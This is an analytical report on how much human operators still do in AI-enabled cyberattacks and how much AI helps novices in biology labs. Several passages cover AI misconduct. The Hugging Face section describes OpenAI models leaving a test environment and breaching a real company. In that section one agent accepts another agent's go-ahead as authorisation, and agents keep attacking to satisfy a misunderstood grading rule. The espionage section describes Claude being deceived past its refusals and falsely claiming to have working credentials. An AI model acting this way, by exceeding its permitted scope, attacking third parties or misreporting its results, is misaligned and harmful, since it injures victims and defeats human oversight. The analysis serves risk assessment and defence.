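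## What human operators did in real intrusions

Three public cases give some evidence of which steps real attackers let AI do. Tests of AI working alone show only which steps it can do. In this section, a bottleneck step is any human-gated step, whether or not it takes skill.

The first two cases involve Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the tool to steal data and extort money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes spies who used it against about 30 organisations. In the third case, in July 2026, OpenAI's own models, without being told to, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

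| Stage | Extortion, 2025 | Espionage, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The operator wrote standing instructions | People built the attack software | OpenAI staff set the task and test conditions |
| Choosing victims | AI searched, using the operator's priorities | People | AI |
| Getting in | AI and the operator | AI, after a person approved | AI |
| Moving through the network | AI, with the operator directing | AI, with a person approving access to sensitive systems | AI |
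| Choosing what to take | AI | AI sorted the data and a person approved the selection | AI |
| Using the results | AI set the ransoms and wrote the demands | Other teams seem to have taken over the access | AI, with no gain in its test score |

Preparation is the only stage that people handled in all three cases.

### One criminal and an AI agent

The extortion campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this kind of operation might once have needed a team of sophisticated attackers, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

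The operator gave Claude a file of preferred methods and priorities. Anthropic describes it as only a guide, since Claude still decided how to enter networks, which data to steal and how to word the demands. Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic included as an illustration, the operator has disabled confirmations. If the real operator did the same, they removed a human approval step by changing a setting.

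It is less clear how much the operator still did. Klein described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end", but in November Anthropic wrote that people had "remained very much in the loop" in this campaign. It added that the operator had started with already compromised access to the victims' networks. Both descriptions could be right if the operator gave frequent instructions and Claude carried them out. In that case the operator's time would have limited the number of victims, but Anthropic does not estimate how much time the operator spent.

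Anthropic also doesn't say how many victims paid. Payment was the weakest step in the expert estimates for ransomware, and an attacker who automated all of their own work would still need the victim to pay.

### Which decisions the spies kept

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In the announcement accompanying its report, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

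Here "campaign" probably means an attack on one target, because the operators started each campaign by entering a target. Thirty complete campaigns would then have required 120 to 180 human decisions, although attacks that failed early wouldn't have reached the later decisions. The difference between the small number of decisions per target and the large total may explain why Anthropic calls the human involvement minimal while CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* describes constant human review.

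A person might make a decision because the AI can't, because the operators prefer to make it themselves, or because someone has to check whether the AI's claims are true. Anthropic doesn't sort the decisions this way, and its evidence supports some of the following classifications much better than others.

| What people did | Most likely reason | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Built the attack software | AI probably couldn't do it alone | Moderate: Klein called it the hardest part, but nobody has reported whether AI tried |
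| Got Claude to take part | Claude's training to refuse | Strong |
| Chose the targets | The operators' choice | Weak: a plausible guess about how a state would work |
| Approved the move from research to attack | Choice, combined with a check | Moderate for the check, weak for the choice |
| Approved the use of stolen credentials | Choice, combined with a check | Moderate for the check, weak for the choice |
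| Decided which data to take and keep | Choice | Moderate: Claude made this decision in the extortion campaign |

Building the attack software is the best candidate for something the AI couldn't do. The software gave Claude its tasks, connected it to ordinary security tools and tracked progress. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the most "human intensive" part. But work that is hard for people isn't necessarily beyond AI, and Claude Code is a programming tool, so it may have helped build the software.

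The operators also had to get Claude to take part, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse. They did this by deceiving the model about what it was doing. Attackers using a model without such safeguards could skip this step even if the model was no better at hacking.

The approvals look more like something the operators chose to keep. Before a person approved an attack, Claude had found a weakness, written an exploit, tested it and recommended what to do next. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude trying to make any of these decisions and failing. The extortionist let Claude choose which data to steal, so a Claude model could make that decision in some form, though perhaps not well enough for spies. A failed intrusion might start a diplomatic dispute, so a government has a reason to keep a person in charge even if the AI's judgement is good.

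The evidence is strongest for human checks of Claude's results. Claude sometimes claimed to have working credentials when it didn't, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's false claims may not be a lasting obstacle, because some are easy to catch. An invalid credential fails the first time anyone tries it. Recognising that a "secret" is already public takes more knowledge, but another AI system with a search engine might manage it. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude made false claims or how many a person caught. Checks matter most just before an action that defenders might notice, since a false lead otherwise wastes only a few hours of the AI's time.

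In a single review, a person could both check the AI's work and decide whether to proceed. In an example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, then a person took 2 to 10 minutes to review its findings and approve the attack, which left little time for careful validation. The operators may have done more checking elsewhere, or they may usually have trusted the AI. In SecureWorld's *Anthropic*, Klein describes them as mostly giving simple oversight commands, which fits with their usually trusting the AI.

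### Why 80–90% of the work is not a speed-up

Amdahl's law can turn a share of work into a limit on speedup only if the share is measured in time. Anthropic calls its figure a share of "tactical work" and doesn't say whether it counted hours, tasks or individual actions.

If AI takes over 90 of the 100 tasks in an attack, the speedup depends on how long those tasks took people compared with the other ten. If the 90 took a minute each and the other ten still take an eight-hour day each, the attack can become only about 2% faster. If the 90 took a day each and the other ten still take a minute each, it can become more than 4,000 times faster.

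If the 80–90% refers to the hours a human team would have spent, and people's remaining work took as long as before, the speed-up would be at most five to ten times. The real speed-up would be lower because the AI's part takes time too.

Anthropic does give times for two parts of the attack:

| Part of the attack | AI's time | Person's time | Person's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
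| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

Even at the top of these ranges, removing the person would make either part only about 17% faster. So human review added little delay if the reviewer was at their desk when Claude finished.

The operators may often not have been available when Claude needed approval. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off. If Claude finished a stage at 7 p.m. and had to wait for approval until 9 the next morning, a five-minute review would delay the attack by 14 hours. Klein offered the working hours as evidence that the group was Chinese, but they also suggest that the AI depended on people more than the short review times imply, because an agent that could run unattended would have had little reason to stop for the night.

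To calculate a speed-up, we would also need to know how long the same attack takes without AI. Klein estimated that the work would have required a team of about ten, but didn't estimate how long they would have needed. The number of operators isn't public. If one operator did the work of ten people in the same number of weeks, the campaign would take 90% less labour but would be no faster.

The times are more useful for estimating how many attacks one person could supervise. If each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, the four to six decisions per target would take between 8 minutes and 2 hours. All 30 targets would then require 4 to 60 hours, or at most about seven of the group's nine-hour days. This estimate leaves out the time spent choosing targets and building the software, and the two examples may not be typical, but it suggests that the approvals did little to limit the number of attacks.

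Building the software probably took much longer, but the group only had to do it once. If it took 30 weeks of work, that would average one week for each of the 30 targets, or half a week each if the group attacked 30 more.

### What critics said about the evidence

Anthropic is the main public source for all of these figures, and several outside experts thought it had published too little. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an intruder. He also thought the techniques were ordinary and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. Those organisations may be able to confirm that the intrusions happened, but they wouldn't learn from the indicators which decisions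 a person had made.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that readers still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. Her second question matters a lot for the 80–90% figure because the group relied mainly on open-source security tools, which attackers could already use to automate some of this work. Part of the AI's share may therefore have replaced a script instead of a person. Klein's reply to the complaint about indicators doesn't answer either question.

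The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic sells closed models, so it might benefit from such rules. This is a good reason to want outside confirmation of its figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Anthropic's announcement originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, a rate hundreds of times lower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, which supports the claim that software was choosing the individual actions, but it doesn't show how much those actions achieved.

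Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house. She suspected they wanted to be seen. If she is right, more secretive groups may divide the work between humans and AI differently.

It seems plausible to me that AI did most of the technical work and people approved the riskier moves, though I can say this only for the activity in Anthropic's logs. The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

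### An intrusion with no operator

The Hugging Face breach began as an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) announced the models' involvement on 21 July 2026 and explained that it had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure the most they could do. An internal research model drove the intrusion, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. That is two or three actions a minute on average, day and night. AI performed all of them, and the high failure rate is another reason not to measure an AI's contribution by counting actions.

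No person chose Hugging Face as a target, approved the intrusion or decided which data to take. The models went there to look for answers to the test, and they made every kind of decision that the spies had kept for themselves ten months earlier. The breach shows that by July 2026 AI could break into a real company without a person approving any of the steps. It doesn't show that Claude could have managed without its reviewers in 2025, because these were newer models from another company.

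People still made the breach possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several of their contributions:

- **The task.** The test had 898 problems, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other during the incident.
- **The safeguards.** OpenAI ran the test without the protections it uses for customers. In a later evaluation, restoring the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
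- **The monitoring.** OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but didn't run them on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.
- **The response to early signs.** An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. Testing then resumed.

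During the breach, an AI agent gave approval to another agent. Some agents refused to take part. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but when another agent told it to go ahead, it treated the message as authorisation. Requiring approval therefore offers little protection if the agent can't tell who is entitled to give it.

Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test and kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a requirement that didn't exist. Any operator who knew the grading rules could have helped simply by telling them that they had finished.

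SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's first account, because it was preliminary and advertised what the company's models could do. Better evidence has since come from Hugging Face's own technical timeline and from an independent investigation of the models' behaviour by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. No victim of the espionage campaign has published a comparable account.

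A criminal who wanted to repeat this on purpose would need a similarly capable model without working safeguards, and enough computing power to run it. OpenAI has locked away the internal model but expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Ready-made attack software in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, attackers could use existing software instead of building their own as the spies had done. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns about programs that use language models to automate stages of an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a similar warning on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CISA names five of these frameworks and the NCSC names six, with three on both lists, so an attacker who loses access to one has others to try.

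The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency largely attributes the lower cost of attacks to widely available frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to build the software and get a closed model to comply with their requests. Ready-made frameworks remove most of the first job and open models can remove much of the second, even if AI gets no better at the decisions the spies kept for themselves.

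Both agencies say the attackers are using familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that it declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from existing attackers doing more and how much from new attackers.

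The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December FBI director Kash Patel promoted a six-step programme to help organisations prepare for intrusions, respond faster and report them. That advice is about defenders' speed and doesn't describe how attackers divide their work.

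Official warnings generally give little detail about the human role. CISA's phrase "automate stages" could mean one stage or nearly all of them. The most specific evidence comes from the NCSC, which found that some attacks left a foothold for further activity by agents or people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). In those cases, a person may take over once the AI is inside, much as other teams seem to have done after the 2025 espionage intrusions.

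The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. The noise fits Irregular's finding that evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill, but the attackers may simply not care about being detected. If AI lets a group make ten times as many attempts and the noise halves each attempt's chance of success, the group still gets five times as many successes.

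Those extra successes do less harm if a person has to follow up each one. Suppose AI gives a criminal group 100 footholds a month and its members have time to exploit 20. Better AI at the entry stage would then only lengthen the queue, and defenders would have more time to find the other 80 intrusions. The queue would disappear if AI agents also did the follow-up.

Investigators could look for such queues in victims' logs, which CISA already urges organisations to collect and store centrally. Long pauses after the initial break-in, followed by activity during office hours, would suggest that people still handle the next stage. A shortage of computing power could also cause pauses, but those wouldn't normally end at 9 a.m. on weekdays.

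## Trials of novices with AI in a biology laboratory

The people behind the 2025 hacking campaigns mostly made decisions at a keyboard, but biological work also needs somebody at a laboratory bench, and a language model can only advise that person. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public test of how much such advice helps beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the advice made no clear difference to how many beginners finished. In this section, the bottleneck step is the stage where the largest share of the people who reach it fail.

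### Eight weeks and 153 novices

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many of these novices already knew some biology. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

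Participants worked alone and without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks together modeled reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the other two were a pipetting warm-up and a measurement task. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

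The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) turned off. All participants, including the internet group, took a four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

Participants knew which group they were in, and so did two coordinators who collected their samples. The investigators, statistician, analysts and other staff did not, and staff assessed samples from both groups in mixed batches. This keeps hopes about AI from influencing the scoring, but knowing their group could still affect participants' effort. Someone without AI might give up early, or try harder to make up for it.

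The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one afterwards.

### Who finished

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
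| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The statistical test was one-sided, checking only for a benefit from AI. Its P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

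The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but only the difference in cell culture came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, that difference was larger, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. With this many comparisons, one low P value is weak evidence, but the speed and the number of attempts also favored the AI group, so AI probably helped with cell culture.

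Help with cell culture couldn't improve the main result much, because cell culture was already the core task that most people passed. By the product rule, raising its success rate from 55% to 69% and changing nothing else would lift completion from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one extra person in a group of 77.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate as the product of the success rates for the three tasks. That is right only if each rate counts only people who had succeeded at the tasks before it. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the virus production rate in the table already reflects success at both. Multiplying it by the cloning rate predicts about four finishers across the two groups, but there were nine. Presumably people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed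 at the next, as in the expert estimates for hacking.

The trial also used a looser standard for completion than this report's definition of end-to-end completion. Participants had unlimited attempts, worked in a laboratory with materials supplied by the study, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant who finished could set up a laboratory or run a whole project alone.

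### What the trial could not rule out

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take roughly 315 people in each group. Aguirre and colleagues had the same problem in their hacking trial.

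The trial can still put a limit on the effect, and there are several versions of that limit:

| Estimate | AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, from a model that pools all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Hong and colleagues added the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is a little less trustworthy than the planned analysis, but the two analyses give similar upper bounds. The trial cannot rule out that AI more than doubled completion, from 6.6% to somewhere between 15% and 17%, though a tripling is unlikely.

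These limits apply to the average novice. The few people who would attempt something dangerous may not be average, and AI could help some of them much more. Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of participants whom AI had helped more and found none, but they could check this only for cell culture because so few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

The results surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict them. The median prediction was 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. Much of the error was in predicting how well novices would do with or without AI. The two medians imply that AI would multiply completion by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The 17 virologists overestimated the most, with median predictions of 30% without AI and 40% with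 it, but the ratio of those predictions is 1.33, almost exactly the pooled model's estimate. The trial is therefore better evidence that novices seldom finish this work than that AI gives them little help.

### Scoring the steps in between

A pass-or-fail result can hide a bottleneck completely. Suppose two groups of 100 people attempt a task with three steps (the numbers are invented):

| Point reached | Without AI | With AI |
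|---|---|---|
| Started | 70 | 90 |
| Passed step 1 | 50 | 75 |
| Passed step 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Passed step 3 and finished | 6 | 6 |

Six people finish in each group, but AI doubles the number who reach step 3, the bottleneck. If a later model let half of the people who reach step 3 with AI finish, 30 would finish, compared with the same 6 without AI. An assessor who had recorded only the finishers would have seen no effect from AI and had no warning of this increase.

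Hong and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. When they split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In its own summary, Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps. In both accounts, the one exception is the final step of cloning. A second statistical model estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

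A 96% probability that AI helped is decent evidence of a benefit, but not of a large one, since even a tiny benefit could produce that probability. The results at the 21 steps also depend on one another. Anyone who passes a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can improve one group's results across a whole series of steps. If AI helps weaker participants reach later steps, they may fail more often there, which would make those steps look harder than they are for everyone else.

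The answer also depends on how the researchers score each step. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the AI group's cloning results. Cloning starts with a planning step that people do entirely on a computer. For this step, the original analysis scored the materials that participants requested, while the reanalysis used their notebooks to score the plan they followed in their last attempt.

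| Scoring | Planned correctly | Succeeded at the bench after planning correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 of 60 | 12 of 56 (21%) | 20% |
| Reanalysis | 29 of 60 | 12 of 29 (41%) | 20% |

Sixty members of the AI group got far enough to request materials. Under the original scoring, nearly everyone planned correctly and bench work was the bottleneck. Under the new scoring, planning and bench work were about equally weak, although the same 12 people succeeded. In the chat transcripts, the AI models often gave wrong advice.

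If all 60 had planned correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a sound plan. But they report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so part of the apparent manual-skill barrier may have been a temporary weakness of the models.

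### A pilot at Los Alamos

In an earlier, smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argued for measuring the parts of a task separately. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each got two attempts at a harmless three-day exercise.

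On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, as did one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test of the final product then confirmed success for three people with AI and two without. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the study can't show how either group would have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it as a pilot and don't claim statistical significance.

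Their more lasting contribution is the advice to divide the work into independent segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, only the people who passed cell culture provided any evidence about virus production. With separate segments, every participant would have provided some. Starting a fresh AI agent at the step where an earlier one stalled applies the same idea.

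Segment tests give the success rate among all participants at each stage, but the product rule requires the rate among those who passed the earlier stages. Multiplying the segment rates would probably understate the completion rate, much as it did for Active Site's nine finishers. Researchers can avoid this by recording which participants passed which segments.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance at all, because people vary too much and samples will always be small. They prefer detailed records of how AI changes what people do. This seems partly right, since detailed records made the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis possible. But a government deciding whether to require safeguards also needs some idea of how large the effect is, and a trial of ten people can't provide that.

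### The same question on a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

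Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

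In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. So a novice with AI can outscore a specialist without it on hard questions, but that doesn't mean the novice could do the specialist's job. Ten people without a science background answered all the shorter questions, so this part of the study is less solid than its many data points suggest.

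On most of the problem sets, the AI models did better alone than novices did with AI help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were the bottleneck in this kind of work, as some evidently didn't use a correct answer the AI gave them or never asked for one.

In one exercise, novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it scored 58%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what AI could have added. If they are right, part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding information that a well-chosen document would also have supplied. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, so the result is weak evidence either way.

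### Knowledge and bench skill

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study as the most rigorous evidence so far on AI and biological risk. The results by task don't fit very well with what the two studies together seem to suggest, that AI gives novices the knowledge they need but they then lack the manual skill. The AI group gained the most in cell culture, which relies heavily on tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group also managed cell culture, which surprised the investigators. The AI group gained nothing in cloning, where planning on a computer matters a great deal.

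I would conclude only that good answers to exam-style questions don't reliably predict success in a job lasting weeks. Benchmark questions are clear and written by experts. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work. The novice can fail at any of these steps, and only the last depends on bench skill.

A future trial could test whether the bottleneck is bench skill or information by giving a third group a plan that specialists had already checked. If that group finished no more often than the others, bench skill would be the bottleneck. If it finished much more often, the barrier would largely be information, which better models can remove.

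Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that in its internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI. This needn't contradict the Active Site result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with and without AI. The important number is how many more novices succeed with AI than without it.

### Did participants use AI well enough?

The two groups might have finished at similar rates because participants got too little out of the models. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, accepts that this may be part of the explanation in a post for his employer, METR (2026). He writes that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI.

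Hong and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest that using AI well may take more skill at prompting than participants already had or learned in the four-hour course. Total AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens and had no clear relationship to success in cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill, since people who are stuck may ask more questions.

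This objection is likely to matter less with newer models. In the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do. If a model can infer what a confused beginner needs, the beginner's prompting skill is no longer a separate barrier.

### A slow trial of fast-changing models

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues call the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and advise against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

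Righetti proposes running trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release still predict anything. He argues that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there.

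A second trial would also be easier to interpret, because researchers now know how often novices succeed without AI. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A repeat as large as the first trial would detect a gain of that size about four times out of five, but it would miss most smaller gains.

Righetti's schedule depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial shows that a company's model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards a few months late, which he thinks may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The company can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

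The median forecast among Parry and colleagues' respondents, after they learned the trial's results, was 7% completion with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range seems too narrow to me because nobody had yet shown how many participants had followed faulty AI advice.

### Novices or experts?

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with partial training can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, so a capable model will probably help that person first. By the time complete beginners succeed in a trial, more skilled people could have had the same help for a year or more. A threshold based on evidence from novices would then be reached too late to account for the more skilled group.

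The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If there are 1,000 novices for every trained biologist, and both are equally likely to attempt an attack, novices will account for most of the successes unless a biologist is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. A ratio that large is plausible when the work has many hard stages. If novices always fail at one stage, their numbers don't matter, but they would suddenly matter if AI removed that stage. This seems a good reason to study both groups, with trials of trained people giving the earlier warning.

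Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% finished with AI. These answers roughly suggest that forecasters think a fivefold rise in novices' success would a little more than double the risk, which would be consistent with about a third of the 0.3% risk depending on what novices can do.

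Righetti agrees that the trial addressed only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. He expects these studies to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students. Some companies already test trained biologists, but on written plans.

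Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so two randomly chosen groups of 20 could be badly matched. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare the two results. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design, in which their ten participants from outside science alternated between working with and without AI.

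## How companies judge the remaining barriers to biological weapons

AI companies have to decide before each release how much protection a model needs, so they can't wait for slow laboratory trials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for biological misuse that describe an attacker and the help a model would have to give. In this section, the bottleneck step is the stage at which a given kind of attacker is least likely to succeed.

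### Which attackers the thresholds describe

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model would have to provide | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | All the physical work |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | An expert | Enough help to develop a highly dangerous new threat | The physical work and some of the expert work |
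| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | Anyone with the right equipment | The whole production process, through connected tools | Supply the equipment and the goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a known weapon and using it | All the physical work |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A substitute for a world-leading specialist | Everything the rest of the team does |
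| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Not specified |

The last column is inferred from the wording. OpenAI published its two levels in April 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats them as the upper two of three risk tiers. The Anthropic rows follow the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025.

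Anterola and colleagues find that the three lower thresholds mean much the same thing, but the companies have judged their models differently under them. Anthropic has treated its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities since Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in ability, but the companies also required different amounts of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI rated their models as a precaution, while Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe additional harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause it.

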